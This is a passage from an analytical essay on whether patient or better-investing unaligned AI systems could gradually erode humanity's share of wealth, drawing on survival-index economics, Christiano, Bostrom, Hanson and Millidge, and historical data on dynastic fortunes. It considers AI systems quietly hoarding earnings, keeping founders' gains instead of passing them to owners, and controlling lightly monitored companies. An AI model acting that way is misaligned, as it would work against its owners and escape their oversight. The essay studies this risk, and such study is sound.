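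The result requires that owners can insure against every risk and that total consumption stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley found that without full insurance, owners with wrong beliefs can win, for example because they are too optimistic about returns and so save more.

Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) extends the index to a growing economy. It adds θ times the economy's growth rate, because owners with high curvature, θ, save less when they expect to get richer. The penalty for wrong beliefs is half the square of the error, after the error is divided by the standard deviation of returns. The table assumes a standard deviation of 16 percentage points a year for stock returns, which is close to the historical figure.

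| Owner | ρ | θ | Overestimates stock returns by | Index if the economy grows 2% | Index if it grows 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient and accurate | 1% | 1 | 0 | 3% | 21% |
| Patient but overoptimistic | 1% | 1 | 3 points | 4.8% | 22.8% |
| Impatient and accurate | 3% | 1 | 0 | 5% | 23% |
| Patient, high curvature | 1% | 2 | 0 | 5% | 41% |

The overoptimistic owner outlasts the impatient one despite a large mistake about stocks. The owner with high curvature ties with the impatient owner when the economy grows slowly and does far worse when it grows quickly. As in the growth models, low time preference alone is therefore not enough to win.

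In Yan's calibrated examples, an investor with wrong beliefs could take hundreds of years to lose half of their share of wealth. Under the formula, if two owners both have θ = 1 and one overestimates stock returns by one percentage point, the ratio of their fortunes halves in about 355 years. A difference of two percentage points in time preference halves it in 35. Ordinary mistakes can therefore persist in a market for centuries, while a modest difference in patience matters within a lifetime. If AI systems erode people's share through markets, the difference in saving will probably contribute more than small differences in forecasting, though large forecasting differences could matter as much.

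In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2020), Jaroslav Borovička described a case in which the losing side survives. His two investors have identical preferences and differ only in their beliefs. Unlike the owners above, they can strongly dislike risk and still be quite willing to shift consumption from one year to another. When one investor's share of wealth becomes small, the other sets the prices, and the small investor thinks those prices offer very good returns. If the small investor is willing enough to postpone consumption, they then save more and their share stops shrinking. Both investors keep a share of wealth indefinitely, for parameter values that Borovička considers plausible.

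People could benefit from the same mechanism only if a falling share of wealth made them save more. In his model, a falling share has this effect because the small investor sees bargains that the large one does not. Both investors have the same time preference, so the mechanism would not help people who agree with the AI about returns but want to spend sooner.

### Whose values would a patient future serve?

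Christiano drew an optimistic conclusion from this kind of selection six years before his essay on strategy-stealing. *Why might the future be good?* (2013) argues that competition need not breed selfishness, though many people assume it would. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as somebody who wants to fill it with copies of themselves, and both can put off spending on what they value. Competition therefore favours whoever cares most about the distant future, whatever they want from it. "What natural selection selects for is patience," Christiano wrote, and he called this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future.

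He thought the pattern had been hard to see in history for two reasons. Animals, including people, rarely plan far ahead, so evolution gave them direct desires for food and children. People also cannot reliably pass on their values to the next generation. A foundation meant to last has to hire new staff, whose views gradually bring its values back towards everyone else's. Machines with stable goals might remove both obstacles.

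Christiano also argued that the influence of most human desires would fade because they concern the near term. He thought that the remaining long-term preferences were fairly altruistic and fairly similar, though he admitted that he was judging mostly by academics and intellectuals. He thought a future that followed these preferences might be ten times worse than one that followed his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thought that altruists would create most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of resources.

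The arithmetic of wealth shares supports the part about patience. In the earlier case, people start with 99% of wealth and spend 3% of their wealth a year, while the AI spends nothing. If one hundredth of human wealth instead belongs to people who also spend nothing, humanity has about two-thirds of all wealth after 153 years rather than half. Its share never falls below about 50%, because the thrifty people keep pace with the AI. They hold about half of human wealth after 153 years and about 99% after 300 years. If Christiano is right about their values, that could be a good outcome for everyone who shares those values. The people who preferred to spend would have enjoyed what they bought but would have little say in what happened next.

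Thrifty people might not stay thrifty. Suppose that in each 30-year generation a tenth of the thrifty fortune passes to heirs who spend like everybody else. The remaining thrifty fortune then shrinks relative to the AI's by about 0.35% a year, and after a thousand years humanity's share is about 3%. Value drift between generations therefore turns a one-off loss back into a compounding one, and Christiano's hope depends heavily on preventing it.

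A reader commenting on Christiano's essay said it relied on three unstated assumptions: people will build systems with stable goals before much more selection takes place, they will manage to give those systems altruistic values, and such systems can survive competition from others. Christiano agreed that values could change during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance of handling this successfully between 50% and 90%. He expected a rival that could not reason about the future to be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. The reader replied that a system with stable goals might be too inefficient to compete with messier designs. Neither had evidence on this point, and there is still little.

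Another objection is that patience does not imply kindness. A religious or nationalist fanatic can care about the next thousand years as much as an altruist, and so can an unaligned AI that starts with 1% of wealth and never spends. Altruists may also be more cautious than fanatics about irreversible steps. Christiano's argument implies only that long-term planners will come to control the future, so a good result depends on altruists outnumbering or outgrowing the others.

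Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was much gloomier in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that much of what people value, such as play, art, love and leisure, uses resources without helping anyone compete. Agents who spend resources on these things would lose ground to agents who work all the time, and evolution might eventually leave a rich and complex civilisation with nobody in it whose life was worth living. He thought the surest protection was a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top that could control how competition works.

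Bostrom and Christiano seem to disagree about whether enjoyment can survive competition, but they could both be right if enjoyment can be postponed. An altruist who saves for a thousand years and then spends everything on happy lives competes as well as any joyless rival until the spending begins. Agents who must enjoy themselves along the way cannot do this, and neither can people who will die before the spending begins, unless they are content for others to benefit instead.

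The economist Robin Hanson doubts that later spending would survive either. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that, with enough further selection, descendants will know plainly that they value having more descendants. People now have a mix of desires that used to lead to children but no longer reliably do. Hanson thinks one simple goal would work better in varied and changing environments. He expects this of biological and artificial descendants alike, and under any kind of government, since under a strong one, those best at gaining its favour would win. He thinks the only way to avoid this is to stop evolution, which would require a powerful civilisation-wide government and risk slow decay.

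Hanson's prediction depends on whether holding some other final goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. Christiano's reasoning implies that it does not, because a good planner will do whatever survival requires for the sake of that goal. Hanson's reasoning implies a small disadvantage in every decision, which selection would eventually act against. Which of them is right might make no difference over a few centuries, but over millions of years even a tiny disadvantage would be decisive, as long as selection continued.

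Selection may not continue. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen an "evolutionary future". His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers won the fights over territory. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent a repeat: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or weapons and defences that make it easy for each community to ignore its rivals. If selection is inevitable without any of them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. For example, if the chance of a world government is 50%, the chance of strong coordination without a world government is 30%, and the chance of easy defence without either is 20%, then the chance that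 all three fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%.

The modern world seems to fit this picture poorly, since countries keep many customs and laws that appear to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi thinks this could be temporary. Incomes are well above subsistence, which leaves room for choice, and technology changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to win before conditions change again. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection would have more time to work.

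### What carries over to AI owners

Hanson (1997) recommended Hansson and Stuart's work in *Evolved Preferences*, a post to a mailing list. Another member asked whether it covered beings that clone themselves, design their offspring or never die, and Hanson replied that he thought the analysis was the same. The formulas suggest that the analysis has the same form for such beings, but with different values.

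Rogers wrote that his formula includes ln(2) because a child is only half a copy of each parent. If offspring were exact copies, the term would disappear, and with it his reason for expecting a rate of 2.4%. Robson and Szentes's criticisms do not affect this point. An AI system that can copy itself exactly would have no genetic reason to favour itself over its successors.

But an AI lineage might not consist of exact copies. Developers have been replacing their leading models about once a year or faster, and a new model may not share the old one's goals. Applying Rogers's formula to goals instead of genes gives a discount rate of −ln(q) ÷ T, where q is the chance that a successor keeps the goals and T is the length of a generation. With a new generation every year, the rate is about 2% a year if q is 98%, close to Rogers's human figure, and more than 10% if q is 90%. A lineage with short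 generations has to copy its goals very faithfully to be more patient than people, and today nobody can guarantee that, even for goals that developers deliberately choose.

Software's freedom from ageing likewise serves whoever controls the system. Assadi notes that software has no natural lifespan, that it can correct errors in its own records, and that an operator could reset a system whose goals had drifted. The deaths of founders and the forgetfulness of heirs would then no longer limit how long a plan can last. People could use these features to keep an AI faithful to its builders' values, and an unaligned AI could use them to preserve its own.

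AI systems that do not age can still be switched off, and Robson and Samuelson's results show why it matters which lineages share that risk. If every AI lineage faces the same yearly risk of shutdown, the risk does not change their relative standing. But if a developer can withdraw all copies of one model together, copying does not protect that model. A lineage with a 2% chance each year of complete withdrawal has about a 13% chance of lasting a century, however fast it multiplies. Wealth in a company's name could outlast the model that managed it, but the next manager might have different goals.

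Extreme patience is most likely to emerge from competition between many AI systems. A single AI could have any time preference, but if a thousand systems differ in patience and own or control what they earn, the survival index implies that the most patient will eventually hold nearly all AI wealth. The average system's patience would then be a poor guide to the long run. The same selection would occur among people, so a small thrifty minority could matter a great deal for humanity's share.

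For now, AI systems are selected much more strongly for what customers will pay for than for patience, because companies decide which systems to copy. A system that quietly hoards its earnings gains no advantage in this selection, and would be at a disadvantage if its owners noticed. Markets start to select for patience only once AI systems keep control of what they earn. Even then the effect takes decades or centuries, because its speed depends on how much more the patient systems save than others do.

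## How much do differences in investment returns add to differences in saving?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people and AI earn the same return and differ only in how much they spend. But wealth grows at r minus c, the rate of return minus the share spent each year, so an extra percentage point of return raises growth as much as spending one point less. An owner who earns 10% and spends 4% grows their wealth by 6% a year, while one who earns 5% and spends 3% grows theirs by only 2%. The table assumes that people start with 99% of wealth and AI with 1%, and that people spend 3% of their wealth a year.

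| People earn | AI earns | AI spends | AI grows faster by | Years to parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 3 points | 153 |
| 5% | 7% | 0% | 5 points | 92 |
| 5% | 10% | 4% | 4 points | 115 |
| 8% | 5% | 0% | 0 points | never |

In the last row, people keep their whole share without cutting their spending, because they invest better than the AI. In practice they would probably need more than three extra points of return. Under the Ramsey model's growth formula, people with a curvature, θ, of 2 consume half of any extra return, so they would need six points.

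### How far apart are owners' returns?

Norway is a good place to measure differences in returns because its wealth tax requires people to report what they own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses about 33 million yearly observations from tax records for 2004 to 2015. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Most of that gap comes from debt, since people at the 10th percentile owe more than they own. On financial wealth alone, such as deposits and shares, the gap was 1.6 points.

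The average krone of net worth earned 3.8% a year after inflation, while the average person earned almost nothing, because heavily indebted people had very poor returns. The average per krone is the relevant one for humanity's share of wealth. Most human wealth belongs to people who earn the better returns, so the gap between a typical household and an expert investor overstates how far humanity as a whole would lag behind a skilled AI.

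Fagereng and colleagues found that some people consistently earned higher returns than others, even after accounting for wealth, the mix of assets and exposure to market swings. Including a stable personal component raised the share of variation in returns they could explain from a third to a half. People at the 90th percentile of this component earned 7.7 percentage points a year more than people at the 10th.

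In *Rich Pickings*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) studied all Swedish households between 2000 and 2007. Eight years of actual returns are too noisy to show what a portfolio normally earns, so they estimated expected returns from how each kind of asset behaves over long periods. The table gives returns above those on Swedish Treasury bills, a nearly riskless investment, before subtracting debt.

| Position by net wealth | Average yearly return | Standard deviation | Compound return |
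| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40th to 50th percentile | 3.6% | 8% | 3.1% |
| Top 10% to 5% | 4.9% | 10% | 4.1% |
| Top 1% to 0.5% | 6.2% | 15% | 4.6% |
| Top 0.1% to 0.01% | 7.7% | 26% | 3.9% |
| Top 0.01% | 7.9% | 32% | 2.9% |

The rich had higher expected returns because they took more risk. Bach and colleagues compared each group's actual returns with those of a passive portfolio that carried the same risks, and the difference was never more than 0.3 percentage points a year. They found no sign that rich people pick investments better.

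The two teams disagree about skill partly because Fagereng and colleagues measure actual returns, while Bach and colleagues measure expected returns. Bach and colleagues think a decade or so of actual returns is too short to reveal anyone's true average. They also object to the Norwegian measure of returns on private companies, which divides accounting profits by the companies' tax value. Fagereng and colleagues reply that expected returns necessarily leave out skill, because two people who hold the same share get the same figure even if one bought at the bottom and the other at the peak. When they valued private companies by a method closer to the Swedish one, the personal component mattered about as much as before.

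Their best evidence that risk is not the whole explanation is that some people persistently earned more interest on insured bank deposits. More educated people also borrowed more cheaply. This looks like a real but modest skill, such as shopping around for a better bank, which software could easily do for everybody.

Wealth itself seems to make people take more investment risk. Bach and colleagues compared twins, who share a family background and often an investment style. Between twins, being in the richest 0.01% was associated with an expected return 4 percentage points higher than being in the middle of the wealth distribution, about the same gap as in the whole population. If upbringing or genes alone explained the risk-taking, the gap should have been smaller between twins.

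Piketty gave a different reason why large fortunes earn more. As Trammell summarises him, the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, and returns rose with endowment size because bigger funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Bach and colleagues found the same pattern among American charitable foundations over 28 years, but the foundations' exposure to the stock market explained all of it. This makes Piketty's explanation less certain, although university endowments may differ because the largest of them use private investments much more heavily.

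### Do returns matter more than saving?

Over a few years, differences in returns alone can raise the richest households' share of wealth. Bach and colleagues simulated a Sweden in which each household earned its actual return but all saved the same proportion of their wealth from wages. The top 1%'s share of wealth rose by 0.41 percentage points a year in the simulation and by 0.32 in reality. In a summary of an earlier draft for the economics website VoxEU, they calculated that the top 0.01%'s share would grow by 4.5% a year if households simply reinvested their returns.

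Much of the difference in investment returns is luck. In the top 0.01%, a fortune's yearly return has a standard deviation of about 28 points in compound terms. Over eight years, one standard deviation of good luck more than doubles a fortune relative to its expected path, while a saving advantage of 3 points a year adds only 27%. But the effect of luck grows with the square root of time, while the effect of saving grows in proportion to time, so the two are equal after about 87 years and saving matters more after that.

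Luck also largely cancels out across millions of owners, so it can move wealth between people without changing humanity's total much. To erode humanity's share, AI systems would need to earn persistently higher returns than people do, which they could do by taking better-judged risks, buying things people cannot buy, or knowing more.

### How much risk makes a fortune grow fastest?

In the Swedish table, the average return keeps rising with wealth, but the compound return peaks among the top 1% and then falls. The richest households earned slightly less in compound terms than households in the middle. Large swings in value reduce compound growth because a fortune that halves has to double to recover. The Kelly rule, described earlier as the winning portfolio in Blume and Easley's model, sets risk at the level that gives the fastest compound growth.

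Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, and you can repeatedly bet any fraction of your money on heads at even odds. The Kelly stake for a bet at even odds is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20% of your money.

| Stake each round | Average gain per round | £100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | £450 |
| 20% | 4% | £749 |
| 40% | 8% | £78 |
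| 100% | 20% | £0 |

Staking 40% doubles the average gain and still loses money in the typical case. The high average comes from a few very lucky gamblers.

Trammell and Patel reach the same result as Blume and Easley for a world where capital earns nearly all income. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who invest roughly by the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. Trammell and Patel add that this doesn't make the rule the best way to invest, since someone may reasonably prefer steadier consumption to the fastest growth.

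Cautious investing could slow the growth of people's wealth about as much as spending does. Suppose stocks beat bills by 5 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The compound return is roughly the average minus half the variance, so someone with half their money in stocks beats bills by 2.2 points a year, and someone with everything in stocks by 3.7. The Kelly investor borrows almost as much as they own, puts it all in stocks and beats bills by 4.9. An AI that invested this way would grow its wealth 2.7 points a year faster than the half-in-stocks investor, before any spending. If people also spent 3% of their wealth each year and the AI spent nothing, the AI's wealth would equal theirs after about 81 years.

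That is close to a worst case. The people who own most human wealth hold far more than half of it in risky assets. Kelly investing can also do badly if the investor overestimates returns. An AI that thought the premium on stocks was 10 percentage points when it was really 5 would borrow so much that its compound return fell to that of bills. As bold investors came to own more of the market, their demand for stocks would probably push the premium down.

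An unaligned AI would not necessarily follow the Kelly rule either, since the rule suits an owner with θ = 1. An AI with θ = 0, for which extra wealth never loses value, cares only about the average gain and would stake everything on the coin every time. Its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6%. The same preference that would lead it to save heavily would also lead it to gamble recklessly. If many such systems existed, most would go bust, and the survivors would probably be more careful.

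People have the opposite weakness, taking too little risk to maximise long-run growth. In the standard model of investment, the best stake in stocks is the Kelly stake divided by θ, so people with θ = 2 take half the Kelly risk. The trait that makes them spend more during a boom therefore also makes them invest more cautiously.

### Investments that are not for sale to everyone

Some of the best investments are private firms, whose shares do not trade on a public exchange. Trammell and Patel say that the private share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Firms' value lies increasingly in their technology, which outsiders find hard to judge and firms may not want to disclose. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more than the public would. New firms also tend to grow fastest before they list, when only founders, early staff and private investors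 own them.

Bach and colleagues found that Swedish households' private firms had high expected returns, but no higher than their risk justified. Access to these firms still matters because investors can diversify away much of the risk. The richest households' private holdings beat Treasury bills by an average of 9.1 percentage points a year, but with a standard deviation of 42 points, which cut the compound advantage to about 0.4 points. About three-quarters of the variance was specific to the firms, and an investor who spread the same money over hundreds of similar firms could remove nearly all of that part. The compound advantage would then be about 7 points, but only very large investors can easily buy stakes in hundreds of firms.

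Returns therefore depend on an investor's size, but need not depend on whether the investor is an AI. The big investors who have the advantage today are people and institutions. An AI with 1% of world wealth would have the same access to private firms, while most households would be shut out. Trammell and Patel note that the public gets partial access through listed firms that own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. They think AI might widen this access by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but they do not expect the gap to vanish.

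### Would AI systems simply know more?

Trammell and Patel do not expect exceptional investing skill to matter once AI does the investing, because people with the same budget for advice could buy the same advice. They concede that some investors might profit early on from private knowledge, though they expect that knowledge to lose its value. They also concede that good advice may cost less per pound invested for large fortunes, in which case the rich would still earn higher returns.

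A commenter on Trammell's essay replied that AI systems, not today's rich, would probably end up owning most capital, citing an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge notes that European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but lost their dominance within a century or two. He thinks human owners of capital could lose theirs in the same way, even if nobody takes anything from them.

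He reasons that a technological revolution changes what counts as capital. Factories and railways replaced farmland, and AI may replace today's assets with things like computing power and AI systems themselves. Owners could keep up by buying a share of everything, but index funds mostly hold established companies, and much of the growth comes from new ones. Some new companies need so little outside money that investors never get to buy in. Managers of a new firm also know more about it than investors do, so they can keep some of the gains. If the managers are AI systems acting for themselves, those gains go to the AIs, which can reinvest them.

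Even a small difference in returns compounds over time. If AI systems keep a fixed fraction of the gains on human-owned capital and nobody spends anything, humanity's share of wealth shrinks each year by that fraction multiplied by the return.

| Fraction of gains that AI systems keep | Years until humanity's share falls from 100% to 50%, at r = 5% | At r = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,386 | 231 |
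| 10% | 139 | 23 |

Here, unlike in the saving argument, the AI needs no wealth to begin with, and an economic boom speeds up humanity's loss of wealth share even if people are as thrifty as the AI.

Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today. If so, a 10% leak is not absurd. But the founders who capture the rest today are people, and humanity would lose only if AI founders kept the proceeds for themselves. Trammell and Patel assume they would not. They describe automated entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", so whoever owns the AI gets the founder's profit. The disagreement is therefore more about whether AI systems work for their owners than about finance.

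If people have advisers and managers as capable as the unaligned AI, and loyal to them, most of Millidge's mechanism fails. The unaligned AI would have no information advantage, and human-owned AI could found its share of the new firms. This is Christiano's strategy-stealing argument applied to investment. Trammell and Patel's argument depends on this loyalty and on the fast-growing firms being for sale. Millidge's depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn, which the law makes difficult in 2026 unless they control a company whose owners barely monitor it.

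He also needs the upheaval to continue. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of wealth earns 10% a year for twenty years while people earn 5%, and after that everybody earns the same. The ratio of human to AI wealth falls from 99 to about 36, which still leaves people with 97% of all wealth. This one-off loss brings parity forward by 33 years if people go on spending 3% of their wealth a year while the AI spends nothing. If people save as much as the AI, their share falls no further. For the loss to compound, new kinds of capital must keep appearing faster than people's advisers can learn to value them.

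## Have thrifty families kept pulling ahead in the past?

No family owns nearly everything today, although the thriftiest families of the past would by now if fortunes compounded for centuries as they do in the growth models. Economists have measured how quickly family advantages fade and debated why. Some of the reasons would not protect humanity from a patient AI.

### Returns above growth

Thomas Piketty gave the best-known version of the prediction. He compared the return on capital, r, with the economy's growth rate, g. If r is 5% and g is 1%, a family can spend four-fifths of its income from capital and its wealth will still grow as fast as the economy. If it spends less, its wealth grows faster than the economy, and it pulls ahead of people who live on wages. The prediction depends on owners saving much of what they earn, as the economist Gregory Mankiw noted in *Why Inheritance Is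 Not a Problem* (2014).

Piketty called r > g the "central contradiction of capitalism" and expected an "endless inegalitarian spiral" (quoted in Mankiw, *Yes, r > g. So What?*, 2015). His later account in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (Crooked Timber, 2016) is milder and treats the gap between r and g as one of several important forces behind wealth inequality.

From 1870 to 2015, wealth in 16 rich countries earned an average of roughly 6% a year after inflation, about twice the growth rate of those economies (Òscar Jordà and colleagues, *The Rate of Return on Everything*, 2019). Shares and housing each earned about 7%, long-term government bonds about 2.5% and short-term bills about 1%. These are averages of yearly returns. Share prices swing so much that the compound return on shares was lower, at a little under 5%.

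Future returns could be lower. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, argued that an ordinary investor could expect about 2% after inflation, because the prices of shares and bonds had risen so far relative to the income they paid. Two of them had earlier calculated that a dollar invested at 5% from the birth of Christ would have grown to be worth a ball of gold larger than the Earth's orbit around the Sun, but nobody has left a fortune alone for anything like that long.

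### What eats a fortune

Mankiw accepts that r is greater than g but calculates that the gap would have to exceed seven percentage points for a dynasty to keep pulling ahead. He estimates that rich families spend about 3% of their wealth a year and lose about another 2% to taxes on inheritances and investment income, even with good tax planning. The wealth is also divided among heirs. If each heir has two children and generations are 35 years apart, the number of descendants grows by 2% a year, so each one's portion shrinks by the same amount. Wealth per descendant therefore grows at r − 7%. The average gap between r and g in Jordà and colleagues' data is about three percentage points.

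Suppose a founder has £100 million when the average income is £40,000, so the fortune equals 2,500 years of average income. Income per person grows at 2% a year, more slowly than the whole economy's 3% because the population grows too. The fortune earns 6% a year and the family spends 3% of it, so after 35 years it has grown to £286 million. Half goes in tax, and two children split the remaining £143 million.

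| Generation | Heirs | Wealth of each | Family total | Each heir's wealth in years of average income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | 1 | £100m | £100m | 2,500 |
| Children | 2 | £71m | £143m | 890 |
| Grandchildren | 4 | £51m | £204m | 310 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8 | £36m | £292m | 110 |

The great-grandchildren are still very rich, and the family as a whole has almost three times what the founder had. But the economy has grown about 23-fold in the meantime, so the family's share of it has fallen by nearly 90%.

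Even if the family had spent nothing for 105 years, each heir's wealth would have grown at 2% a year, the same rate as average income. The family's total wealth would have grown at 4% a year, one percentage point faster than the economy.

Mankiw's figure for division among heirs assumes that the heirs marry people without money. If heirs marry each other, their children inherit from both sides, and a class of rich families with two children per couple loses nothing through division. In the example, each heir's wealth would still fall relative to average income, but by 1% a year instead of 3%. The figure for spending is also uncertain, since some rich people save far more than others.

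### Florence and England

Economists study how wealth persists in families by estimating an intergenerational elasticity, which measures how much of a percentage difference in wealth between ancestors remains between their descendants. At 1 the whole difference remains, and at 0 none of it does. Families that kept pulling ahead would produce an elasticity above 1.

In 1427 Florence surveyed its citizens' property in order to tax it. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched surnames in that survey with surnames in the city's tax records for 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both, covering about 52,000 present-day taxpayers. The elasticity between ancestors and descendants was 0.02 to 0.03 for property and about 0.04 for earnings. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile in 1427 had about 12% more property and earned about 5% more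 in 2011 than people whose ancestors were at the 10th.

It is remarkable that any advantage survived for six centuries, but it shrank enormously. With an elasticity of that size, a final gap of 12% implies that the richer ancestors had been between 40 and 300 times as wealthy as the poorer ones.

Sharing a surname with someone from 1427 does not prove descent from them, and families that left Florence or died out are missing. When Barone and Mocetti assumed that the missing families had kept no advantage, the property elasticity fell to 0.010 but stayed positive. They also reassigned the surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave as strong a link as the real names. Their measure of wealth in 2011 covers only property, which they estimated from the income it produced, so they may have missed fortunes in shares.

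Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, followed 634 rare surnames, each held by 40 people or fewer in 1881, through English and Welsh records of deaths and estates. People with the surnames that were richest at death between 1858 and 1887 typically left about 190 times as much as the average person. Over the following generations, that multiple fell to about 27, then 10, then 5, and then a little under 4 for people who died between 1999 and 2011.

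That decline corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7 per generation (0.74 when Clark and Cummins include the merely prosperous names). When they linked individual fathers to their children, they got only 0.43, a difference they attribute to luck. What a man leaves at death reflects his family's lasting position, which his children inherit, and also accidents that they don't inherit, such as a bad investment in his last years. These accidents make wealth seem to fade quickly when one father is compared with one child, but they cancel out across hundreds of people with the same surnames.

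The Florentine result fits the slower rate. If each 30-year generation kept about 83% of the previous one's advantage, an elasticity of 0.025 would remain after 584 years. At 43% per generation, the remaining advantage would have been too small for any study to detect by 2011. Barone and Mocetti also found that mobility was much lower in fifteenth-century Florence than it is now, which could explain a rate slightly above the English one.

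In England, the elasticity of wealth between generations did not fall even as inheritance tax rose steeply. The top rate was about 4% for people who died between 1858 and 1887, and it averaged 69% for those who died between 1960 and 1993. If these families had mainly passed on money, such heavy taxes should have sped up their decline. Clark and Cummins conclude that families pass on a general "social competence", which each generation uses to build up wealth again.

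Clark and Cummins's evidence has gaps. The early valuations left out land, so they probably understate how rich the old landed families were. Only 15% of adults who died in the first period left an estate large enough to need official valuation, so they had to assume a figure for the rest. According to Barone and Mocetti, Raj Chetty and colleagues object that studies of distinctive surnames measure how quickly groups converge, and that individuals may converge faster. This objection matters less for competition between groups, such as humans and AIs.

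If rich families recovered because they were competent, full automation would take away their means of recovery. Trammell expects the knowledge, culture and genes that parents pass on to matter much less once wages are gone. Heirs would then depend almost entirely on inherited money, and an heir who squandered it could not earn it back.

### Rich lists

Studies of the richest Americans seem to contradict this persistence. Arnott and colleagues used the Forbes 400, a yearly list of the wealthiest Americans that began in 1982, to estimate that heirs typically halve their inherited wealth, relative to income per head, every 20 years or less, compared with about 23 years in the worked example above. They also found that at least half of the wealth at the top was first-generation money at any given time, and that the Astors, Vanderbilts and Carnegies had almost disappeared from the top.

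People tend to enter a list of the richest when their fortunes are near a peak, so many would slip down it even without spending extravagantly. Those who fall off it can still be extremely rich. Arnott and colleagues are open about their politics, which range from Arnott's free-market libertarianism to Bernstein's comfort with active government. All three object to Piketty's case for redistribution.

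Turnover at the top has since slowed. *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400* (Fernholz and Hagler, 2024) groups spouses, parents and children on the list from 1985 to 2020 into family dynasties. The top 50 dynasties' share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35% to almost 55%. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.7, and fewer new families entered the top 50 or top 100.

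This could be the start of the spiral that Piketty feared, but 35 years is only one generation. Fernholz and Hagler suggest that the richest may have earned higher returns, that more people on the list may have died in the early years, or that the list became more accurate. Their starting date also matters, because the share of American wealth held by the richest was high in the 1920s, fell to a low around 1980 and has risen substantially since, as Atkeson and Irie describe.

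The surname studies and the rich lists mostly agree once it is clear what each one counts. Take a family with 1,000 times the average wealth and an elasticity of 0.74. Its children have about 166 times the average, its grandchildren 44 times and its great-grandchildren 16 times. Judged by a rich list, the dynasty has collapsed, though a surname study would still find it far above average after three generations. Neither source would show the family pulling ahead.

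Averages could still hide an exception, and in the growth models a single very patient family can end up with most of the wealth. But such an exception would be hard to miss by now. The Florentine survey covered about 10,000 families. If one of them had started with an average fortune and grown it two percentage points a year faster than the rest, it would have owned more than 90% of the city's wealth by 2011. Wars, inflation and confiscation interrupted some fortunes, but Trammell thinks the important limit was that somebody in the family eventually splurged.

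### The class that fell behind

In Britain, a thriftier class once overtook a richer one. When the country began to industrialise, landowners were by far the wealthiest group. By the early twentieth century, families who had made their money in industry, trade and finance had passed them. In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti attribute the change to these families' greater patience.

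In their theory, parents can teach their children to be patient, but this takes effort, so they do it only if patience will pay. A craftsman or merchant earned little as an apprentice and much more later, so children who could put up with lean years did well. A landowner's heir received rent from the start and learned to enjoy leisure instead. Labourers' wages hardly rose with age, so their parents had little reason to teach patience either. The theory also requires that people cannot easily borrow, because an apprentice who could borrow against his future earnings would not need to endure lean years. For centuries the middle class's habits brought only modest rewards, until factories gave thrifty people something very profitable to invest in.

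Thrift alone could have let the middle class catch up with landowners. Suppose landowners began with nine times as much wealth as the middle class and both earned the same return. If the middle class spent less, so that its wealth grew two percentage points a year faster, it would have caught up in about 110 years, roughly the time from the first cotton mills in the 1770s to the 1880s.

An extra two points of return would have had the same effect, though, and landowners had reason to earn less. From the 1870s, cheap American grain pushed down farm prices and rents in Britain. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after the factories appeared. If patience had been the main cause, their lead should have eroded steadily over that century. A late, sharp fall looks more like a collapse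 in the value of what they owned, although steady erosion can also go unnoticed for a long time when one side starts far ahead.

Doepke and Zilibotti can reply that a difference in returns is an incomplete explanation. Landowners had more money and better credit than anyone else, so they should have been the first to build factories if factories paid more than farms. Some did invest in mines, canals and city property. Many others could not easily sell their land because family settlements required them to pass it on intact, which could have kept even a patient heir in farming.

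Another explanation is luck combined with numbers. The middle class was far larger than the aristocracy, many of its members started businesses, and we remember the ones who did not go bankrupt. With so many attempts, a few enormous fortunes would have emerged even if manufacturers were on average no thriftier than aristocrats.

Patience probably played a part, but it is unclear from this case how large a part. Doepke and Zilibotti's model fits the pattern, but nobody has good figures for what each class saved. After full automation, most people would live on income from what they own, as the landowners did. If their theory is right, parents would then have less reason to teach patience, even though it would matter more.

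### One family's spending is another's income

All of these comparisons are between people. When the Vanderbilts' heirs spent their inheritance, the money went to architects, cooks and shopkeepers, and the railway shares they sold went to other savers. The family's share of wealth shrank, but humanity still owned everything because there was no other kind of owner.

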